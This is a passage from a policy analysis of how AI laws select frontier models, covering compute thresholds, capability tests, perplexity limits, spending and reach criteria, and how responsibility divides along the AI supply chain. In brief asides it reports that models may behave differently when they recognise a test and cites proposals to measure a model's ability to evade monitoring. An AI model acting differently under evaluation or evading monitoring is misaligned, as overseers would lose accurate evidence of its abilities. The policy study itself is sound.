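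The change has also weakened Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute. They made it because later training usually added about 1% to the total and, with one small exception, never more than 14%. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, by September 2025, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every four months. The EU and California were right to count later training too.

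Training-compute thresholds do not count the compute that a model uses after deployment. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to this compute. Yet a user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. With such improvements, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP or more.

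They answer that these techniques are available to everyone and that some work better on larger models. The techniques therefore raise the capability of models in general more than they change which models are most capable, and a regulator can allow for them by setting the threshold lower. There is also a practical reason not to count the compute used to run a model, which is that a developer cannot know at release how long its customers will let it run. Extra reasoning costs money every time, which limits what a poorly funded attacker can do, but this limit is weakening. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

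### Biology and other specialised models

Some models that could help with weapons need little compute because they do only one thing. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein structure, take about a hundred times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A search by Epoch AI found no biological model above 10^25 FLOP, so a general threshold at that level would miss all of them.

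Biden's order tried to solve this with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By mid-2024 one protein model had exceeded this threshold sixfold, and several others were within a factor of ten of it, but Hooker saw no sign that these models were much riskier than earlier ones. The word "mainly" also created a loophole, because a developer could keep biological data just below half of the training set and face only the general threshold of 10^26.

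Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for biology models, where data quality matters more and there is little research on scaling. The EU and the American states exclude such narrow models by definition, whatever their training compute, so regulating them requires other means.

A single threshold can also be unfair to developers of multilingual general-purpose models. Hooker points out that these models need extra compute for each language they cover. Covering another language does not in itself make a model dangerous, so this side effect is awkward for the European Union, which has 24 official languages.

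### Uncertain estimates and gaming

When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI may infer its training compute from benchmark scores. In its tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

Developers have better information, but their results also depend on their assumptions. *Thomson* (2026) applies the EU's hardware-based method to the training of Thomson-1.0-Large and gets 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The calculation uses measured chip utilization for each stage. Assuming 30% utilization throughout would have given less than half as much. The difference did not matter here, because both results are far below the 10^25 threshold. For a model near the threshold, a difference this large would far exceed the 30% error that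 the Commission allows.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, is such a model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses 49 billion parameters for each token and learned from more than 32 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) = 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 6% below the threshold and covers only pre-training. Another two trillion tokens would have taken the model past 10^25. The EU also counts later training and the generation of private synthetic data, and either may have taken the model past the threshold. Nobody outside the company can tell from these figures whether the model is above it.

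A company could also stay below a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that has already been trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- enlarging a trained model instead of training a large one from the start
- relying on more compute at the time of use

The EU's count deals with much of this, because it includes the compute used to train earlier models whose weights went into the new one. It is less clear whether California's count includes compute that another company used. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model adds almost no compute of its own. Neither set of rules stops a developer from using less compute to train a model and more to run it.

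A developer could score badly on a benchmark on purpose, but training compute is harder to game because using less of it generally produces a worse model. The temptation is greatest just above the threshold, where a small cut in compute would remove all the extra duties and barely reduce performance.

### Capable models below the threshold, weak models above it

DeepSeek-V3 was an early sign that the EU threshold might miss important models. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained it further to make the reasoning model R1, which in January 2025 seemed to have caught up with OpenAI's o1, released months earlier.

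One of its successors, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token, which implies about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. After a later round of fine-tuning, it scored 50 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. DeepSeek updated the model again in September. In the company's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the new base model performed about as well as V4-Pro's, although it uses only 8 or 16 billion parameters per token. If it was trained on the same number of tokens as V4-Pro, it took between a sixth and a third of V4-Pro's compute.

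None of these models was clearly the best in the world, so it is debatable whether a rule aimed at the frontier should have covered them, though a rule aimed at danger perhaps should have. In the EU, the Commission could still designate them, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no similar provision.

Many models above the threshold are also unimpressive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight times as much as the pre-training of V4-Flash, yet it is now far behind the leading models. Epoch AI also notes that Llama 4 Behemoth, which used an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, did not clearly beat the best models even in its own time. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

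These cases count against the claim in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". That fairly described the GPT models up to GPT-4, but not GPT-5.

No study published in the past year seems to have tested the legal thresholds directly against what models can do. The nearest evidence is the general relationship between compute and capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes from Epoch AI's work a slope of about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This makes ten times the compute worth about 15 points:

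6.5 × ln(10) ≈ 15

By the same formula, a sixfold improvement in efficiency over a year is equivalent to about 12 points. The top three models in September 2026 scored 166, 164 and 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and a four-point gap corresponds to less than a doubling of compute. So compute is a good way to separate models of the same age that differ at least tenfold in compute, but it cannot rank the leaders. It is also misleading for models released a year or two apart, and a fixed threshold does not account for a model's age.

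### How many models will pass the thresholds?

As chips improve and budgets grow, more models pass any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many will do so by projecting the industry's total compute use and dividing it among models. They expect the total to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold and the historical rate of 6.3-fold, with the forecast given three times the weight.

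They assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest. Because the size of the largest model is uncertain, they let its share of the year's training compute vary between about 5% and 50%. Their program then draws models at random until the compute runs out, and repeats this a thousand times.

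| Threshold | Estimated count, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecasts are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. Kumar and Manning checked the method by applying it to 2020–2023, and all the true counts fell within its intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years.

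A second forecast gives similar results. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. But both forecasts extrapolate from the same dataset, so they could easily be wrong in the same way.

The counts available in 2026 do not settle the matter. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, which may explain why the count looks low beside a forecast of 51 to 119. The figure of more than 30 models reported in May 2026 may come from the same list. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

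The dataset behind the forecasts is also incomplete because it covers only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the dataset is not a census. At 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models in 2025, of which only 156 were notable. The gap should be smaller near the frontier, where few models go unnoticed. But the forecasts also count models that nobody offers in the EU, and the EU's rules do not apply to those.

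Even so, the likely growth in the number of models is large relative to the regulator's staff. If the Commission's evaluation unit kept the 36 staff it had in July, the median forecast would give it about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five by the end of 2028. Most of the new models would not be frontier models in any ordinary sense. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, but only about 15 within a factor of ten of the largest.

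## What could replace or supplement a compute threshold?

A law could select models by their dangerous abilities, how close they are to the best model, the size of their developer, the number of their users, or a regulator's case-by-case decision. A good criterion lets developers know before release whether the rules apply, is hard to game, and identifies the riskiest models. None of these alternatives meets all three conditions, so the most practical designs use an easy-to-apply criterion to decide which models to test.

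The need for an alternative became clearer in December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, most of these models are not "frontier models" under California's law.

### Dangerous-capability tests

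The most direct approach is to regulate a model if tests show that it can do something dangerous. Testers might check whether it can break into a simulated company network, or whether novices plan a laboratory procedure better with the model than with a search engine. This criterion tracks risk more closely than any other, and it applies equally to small and large models with the same ability.

If a law applies only to models with a dangerous ability, someone has to test for that ability, and a developer that never does has no duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that this would discourage developers from investigating their models or disclosing what they find. That would be a serious loss, because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers.

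Timing is another difficulty, because a developer can test a finished model before release but needs to know earlier how well to protect the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A reasoning model usually does better with more time, so the law would have to specify how long the model may work and which tools it gets. A developer that wanted a low score could test briefly and without tools. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become better at recognising tests (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

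Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider special duties for developers whose models clearly show highly dangerous capabilities. They advise caution because experts disagree about which capabilities are highly dangerous and what evidence would prove that a model has them.

### Distance from the best model

A relative threshold would cover every model within a fixed distance of the current best. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but doesn't specify how close a model must be. That distance could be measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory, a method from exam design that jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each candidate. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that a model can therefore get a score without being tested on every benchmark.

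Suppose a law had covered every model scoring within 10 points of the best one. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, a score of 136.6. That December, when o1 led with 142.7, the threshold would have been 132.7, so the law would have covered o1-mini. In April 2025, o3 scored 147.1, which would have raised the threshold to 137.1. The law would then have stopped covering o1-mini seven months after its release, even though its capabilities had not changed.

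Even that result would have been uncertain, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini, 133.0 to 138.0, includes scores on both sides of the threshold. Scores also vary between versions of the index. Anthropic's internal version gives o3 149, two points more than Epoch AI's. A law would have to name one version and specify how to treat models whose intervals include the threshold.

A relative threshold is attractive because it keeps up with progress without new legislation. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a threshold 10 points below the best score would cover a leading model for about eight and a half months. A developer can measure its own model's score before release. It cannot know what its rivals will release, but a better rival model can only raise the threshold, so any surprise would reduce the developer's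 obligations.

A developer could make its model do badly on purpose, though outsiders can repeat the benchmarks once the model is public. The larger problem is that the index measures general ability. If the best models become able to help make a pathogen, a model 15 points behind them may soon be able to as well, but the law would not cover it. A relative threshold therefore suits a law about the newest abilities much better than one about a fixed danger.

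### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a measure that reflects better algorithms, as compute does not, but doesn't require a test for each danger. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

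log-perplexity = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 ≈ 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 ≈ 4

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the post puts GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

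Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. This would be an industry standard, but a law could also use perplexity to decide which models it covers. Developers could apply such a threshold early, since they can measure perplexity as soon as pre-training ends and forecast it roughly before then.

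Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
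|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out much greater ability.

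These examples come from a period when pre-training changed little. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Perplexity may therefore be a better measure of the latest models than of those from 2024 and 2025, though it would still miss whatever reinforcement learning adds.

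Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the measure by changing its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够*, 2026, a Chinese news report). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It would give some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Perplexity is therefore much easier to game than compute.

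Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that a model will behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and according to the Chinese report, there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another model gives the three-token text above the same overall probability, 1/64, but divides it into six tokens. Its log-perplexity is half as large, about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit for this reason. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for the difference is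 easy. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of the problem, but each laboratory currently uses its own set.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party administers it. They think it would slow progress even if companies stored up better algorithms in the meantime, and that later versions could correct its flaws. This argument supports a voluntary limit, which can start out crude, but a statute needs a number that companies cannot change without changing the model.

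Kaplan would instead track three things together: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working in the laboratories would check the figures. These measures would cover more of the danger than loss does, but they could be enforced only against a company that already has auditors.

### Thresholds on the company

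Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broad AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

Their main argument is that some of the danger comes from what a company does rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous in combination, such as a skilled autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

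Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank behind it fails, so the law supervises the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks, because their models change constantly and need continuous monitoring.

This approach also avoids the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the models it is training, storing or using, and would also report major decisions made between those regular reports. It would make no legal difference whether the company called a model new or updated.

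A company can readily predict whether a spending threshold will apply to it, because it knows its budget before it starts training. A spending threshold also spares small firms. Compute thresholds once spared them indirectly, because only large companies could afford the biggest pre-training runs. Caputo (2025) argues that the end of that era has serious consequences for rules based on it.

A company might try to evade the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue. The definition of the spending is a weaker point, because the sample law counts work on models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company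 could argue for years about which of its projects qualify.

The most serious objection is that small firms can also build capable models. A start-up that distils a leading model for a few million dollars would fall below any likely threshold on spending or revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because those companies will usually encounter new dangers first.

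A law could also use measures of what happens inside a company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks AI's share of the work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures track the risk of runaway self-improvement more closely than a compute budget does. But outsiders cannot see them, and a company could define "research performed by AI" to suit itself.

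### Reach

Some harms depend mainly on how many people use a model. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand, it harms 10 people when it screens 10,000 applicants and 10,000 when it screens 10 million. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a way to measure reach for the EU AI Act. They are concerned with risks such as bias, which matter when a model is widely used, even if it is far from the frontier. The study was prepared for the Commission's research service and does not represent the Commission's position.

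The Act is ambiguous about whether systemic risk requires high capabilities. The European Commission's *Recital 111* presents significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the same sentence begins by stating that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities.

Reach, meaning how many people use a model, is a poor guide to rare, extreme harms, because one user is enough to make a pathogen. A developer also cannot know a model's reach before release, so rules based on it have to start later, as they do for large online platforms. Users are also hard to count. A single business customer may pass requests from millions of people to the model, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers. Unless the law counted similar models together, a company could keep each one below the threshold by spreading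 its users across them.

### Designation by an authority

A regulator that decides case by case can consider all of this evidence at once. It can designate a distilled model that took little compute to train, or leave out a large one that turned out to be harmless. Developers have no fixed number to stay just below, though they can still withhold information or lobby.

Rules are less predictable when a regulator decides case by case which models they cover. A developer may not learn that the rules apply until it has finished the model, and a regulator that relies on public information may act only after release. The regulator also needs enough skilled staff to identify the right models. The EU reduces the uncertainty by publishing criteria and letting providers ask for reassessment. The American federal government has been less open about its approach. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*,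 from ARI, an advocacy group that favours federal regulation, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers effectively need the government's permission to release a model but cannot tell what they must do to get it.

Designation works best as a correction to a general rule. If it is the only way into the regulated class, any model the regulator overlooks stays outside that class.

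### Three models compared

Three invented models show where the criteria differ. The large model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has 80 million users. It scores six points below the best model on the Epoch index and can help an amateur make a pathogen. Its developer spends $5 billion a year on AI research.

The distilled model has the same score and the same dangerous ability, but took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It has 200,000 users and comes from a start-up that spends $50 million a year. A university spin-off with a $10 million budget trained the biological model on genetic sequences, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP. It has 500 users and can design dangerous viruses, but it cannot answer ordinary questions, so it has no score on the index.

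| Criterion | Large model | Distilled model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP, for comparison | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Dangerous-capability test | Covered if someone tests it | Covered if someone tests it | Covered if someone tests it |
| Within 10 points of the best model | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Developer spends over $1 billion a year | Covered | Missed | Missed |
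| More than a million users | Covered, but only after release | Missed | Missed |
| Designation | Covered if the regulator acts | Covered if the regulator notices it | Covered only if the law extends to narrow models |

Every criterion can cover the large model, so the choice matters mainly for the other two models. The index covers the distilled model, and applying it takes no special investigation because anyone with access to the model can run public benchmarks on it. A criterion based on reach might cover the model a year later if it became popular. By then, the start-up could not recall the copies if the weights were open.

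Only a dangerous-capability test or a designation can cover the biological model. But the Commission could not designate it under the AI Act, because it isn't a general-purpose model.

### A cheap filter followed by testing

A combined design solves the problem of who must run the tests. A criterion that is easy to measure determines which developers have to test their models, and the test results determine which models need strict safeguards. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as the initial criterion, but it could also be company spending or a score on an index.

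The two stages produce different kinds of error. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which ten are dangerous. A filter selects 60 for testing, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the tests identify seven of those. Three dangerous models are missed, two by the filter and one by the tests. A lower filter that selected 100 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, would require 40 more rounds of testing.

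Models that the filter misses are not tested, so lawmakers should set the filter lower than they would set a threshold that triggers strict duties by itself. How low depends on what a round of testing costs and who pays for it, since a test that a large laboratory can easily afford could use up a start-up's budget.

How a law combines its criteria matters just as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe hybrids in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP puts the whole company under supervision, either by itself or in combination with a spending test. A law that requires both exempts more small firms but misses more capable firms. If either is enough, a company that spends billions stays covered even when better algorithms bring all its models below 10^26 FLOP, as they already have for most of Anthropic's recent models.

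Neither version covers the start-up with the distilled model. To cover it, a law could add a second trigger for testing, such as scoring within a set distance of the best model on public benchmarks. The regulator could run these benchmarks itself, so it would not rely on the start-up to report its scores. The regulator would still learn of an open-weight model only after release. By then it could not control the copies, but it could still warn those who have to defend against the model.

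## Why is responsibility for an AI system hard to divide?

Responsibility for an AI system is hard to divide because usually no single company has both the knowledge and the control needed to prevent harm. The model developer can test and change the model but knows little about how customers use it. The deployer knows what it uses the system for but usually cannot inspect or change the model. The system builder between them chooses the instructions and the interface, but often does not know how the developer trained the model or what the deployer does with the results.

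Suppose a hospital uses a screening tool to rank 400 job applicants, and the tool puts almost everyone who has taken parental leave near the bottom. The underlying model's training text gave it a slight tendency to treat career gaps as a weakness. The software company that built the tool instructed the model to favour continuous experience, which made the tendency much stronger. The hospital then interviewed only the top 40 applicants. A change to any one of these might have got the parents interviews, so the model's developer, the software company and the hospital can each truthfully say that the others contributed.

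### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or everyone together. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they had a valid excuse.

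Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the excuse that somebody else would have done the same, which companies in an AI supply chain could also use. A developer might say that if it had not sold the model, a competitor would have sold a similar one. But every competitor could say this too, and then nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore still counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had the alternatives not existed.

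The other excuse is ignorance. Thompson argues that an oil executive can be responsible for a drilling crew's mistake without having foreseen which safety procedure the crew would skip, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By the same reasoning, never having heard of the hospital is a poor excuse for a model developer that knew many customers screen applicants with its model.

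Thompson's remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, who must monitor how an organisation works and get its defects corrected. If they neglect this, it is clear whom to blame. Under the EU's Code of Practice, model providers must similarly allocate responsibility for risk among their staff. But a hospital, a software company and an AI laboratory have no common board to appoint an overseer, so the law has to divide the work between them.

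The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. She described it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and the ownership of software without liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies these barriers to machine learning.

In the 1990s the many people involved in building a system mostly worked for one company, which might buy in finished components. Today a supplier often keeps its component on its own servers and continues to control it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that typically no one controls the whole supply chain, and that its members may not even know of each other. They do not conclude that all members are equally responsible. For example, a company that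 only rents out storage may have no real influence on which applicants an AI tool rejects.

### What each company can see

A company generally knows the suppliers and customers it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the company's "accountability horizon". Assessing risk properly requires knowing both how the developer made the model and what the deployer will do with it. In many cases, nobody knows enough about both, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk management is a suitable basis for governing these systems. This seems too pessimistic, since partial knowledge can still prevent a good deal of harm. For example, a developer can test whether its model penalises career gaps without knowing which hospitals will use it.

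Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why a business may not learn of a risk in the AI it uses:

- A supplier knows of the risk but does not pass the information on, most likely for commercial reasons.
- The supplier does not know that it has created the risk.
- The risk appears only when several suppliers' technologies work together.

A duty to disclose helps only with known risks. Someone has to run tests to find the others, and when a risk comes from a combination, as in the hospital's case, those tests have to cover the finished system.

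Outsiders also have trouble working out who supplies whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, searched for public documents about 36 large model developers and extracted the business relationships described in them. They identified about 9,700 organisations from over 13,000 documents. But public documents leave out private deals, and because the search began with large developers, the map is less complete for the small system builders and deployers further down the chain.

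### What developers tell their customers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to the index may explain much of this fall, since 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. But some developers did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

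| Information | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Other models that the model derives from | 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

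Developers say much more about what customers may do with a model than about what might go wrong with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers have a commercial reason for this, since good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could be used in lawsuits.

The index measures only public information, and paying customers may get more in confidence. It also predates the start of EU enforcement in August 2026. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, which suggests that business customers can obtain information when developers have to compete for them. But OpenAI scored 35 and Google 41, so customers of some of the most widely used models had much less public information.

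Developers also get too little information. IBM and Writer, the two most transparent companies in the index, said that deployers do not tell them how much they use the models or for what purposes. Without this information, a developer may not find out that its model is harming people.

Contracts also make responsibility hard to divide. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers typically offer small customers non-negotiable standard terms. Providers disclaim legal responsibility for the consequences of using their services and reserve the right to change or withdraw them, so a hospital that tested its screening tool in March might be using a different model by May. Nissenbaum observed similar disclaimers in the 1990s, but customers then had their own copy of the software. A provider that runs the model on its own servers keeps far more control, which is a reason for it to accept more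 responsibility.

This evidence dates from 2023 or earlier and mostly concerns small customers. Large customers can probably negotiate better terms. A contract also does not always determine who is responsible. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently looked at who actually controls the processing of personal data, regardless of the contract. But a customer that wants to challenge a provider's terms on this basis has to sue or get a regulator's help.

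### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A well-known economic principle places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, often called the "cheapest cost avoider". Its advantage is that nobody has to decide who was the main cause. Reed and colleagues similarly include "preventive capacity" among their criteria for allocating responsibility, alongside each party's contribution, knowledge and control. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes control, foreseeability, benefit and capability as criteria. Under any of these three approaches, several companies can be responsible at once.

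Suppose 1,000 deployers use products built on the same model, and each has a 2% chance of suffering or causing €1 million of harm in a year:

1,000 × 0.02 × €1 million = €20 million of expected harm

The developer can spend €500,000 on a partial fix that halves the expected harm. Each deployer can also check its own system for €2,000, or €2 million across all deployers, which halves whatever harm would otherwise remain.

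| Measures taken | Cost of the measures | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €20 million | €20 million |
| Deployers' checks only | €2 million | €10 million | €12 million |
| Developer's fix only | €0.5 million | €10 million | €10.5 million |
| Both | €2.5 million | €5 million | €7.5 million |

The developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But even after the fix, the checks cost €2 million and prevent €5 million of harm, so society would miss a further gain of €3 million if the law gave only the developer a duty.

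The result depends on how many deployers there are. The fix on its own saves €10,000 per deployer, so it pays for itself only if there are more than 50 of them. For a specialised model with 20 customers, the developer would spend €500,000 to prevent €200,000 of harm, and the checks alone would be better. General-purpose models tend to have many customers, which strengthens the case for duties on their developers.

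What a deployer should do may also depend on what the developer has done. For example, a €7,000 check might prevent €10,000 of harm if the developer has not fixed the model, but only €5,000 if it has. The check would be worth its cost only in the first case, so a deployer that does not know whether the developer has fixed the model cannot tell whether the check is worthwhile.

Developers and deployers might not reach the best result by themselves. No deployer would pay €500,000 for a fix that saves it at most €10,000. Fifty or more deployers could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay. A developer that has disclaimed responsibility gains from making the fix only if doing so attracts customers or protects its reputation.

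The calculation assumes that the checks catch problems the fix has missed, since otherwise they would add nothing. It also leaves out how the harm is distributed. An expected harm of €20 million could mean that about 20 deployers have an accident every year, or that there is a 2% chance of one fault hitting all 1,000 at once and causing €1 billion of harm. The second is worse, because the companies might be unable to pay for the damage, and it is more likely when everyone relies on the same model. This is another reason to fix faults at their source.

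### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Some governments prefer to regulate the uses of AI and leave the models largely unregulated. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the risks came from AI's applications, not the technology. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. The final Act does regulate models, but the idea remains influential. Teichmann describes the British approach as "context-driven", and most countries still place few duties on model developers.

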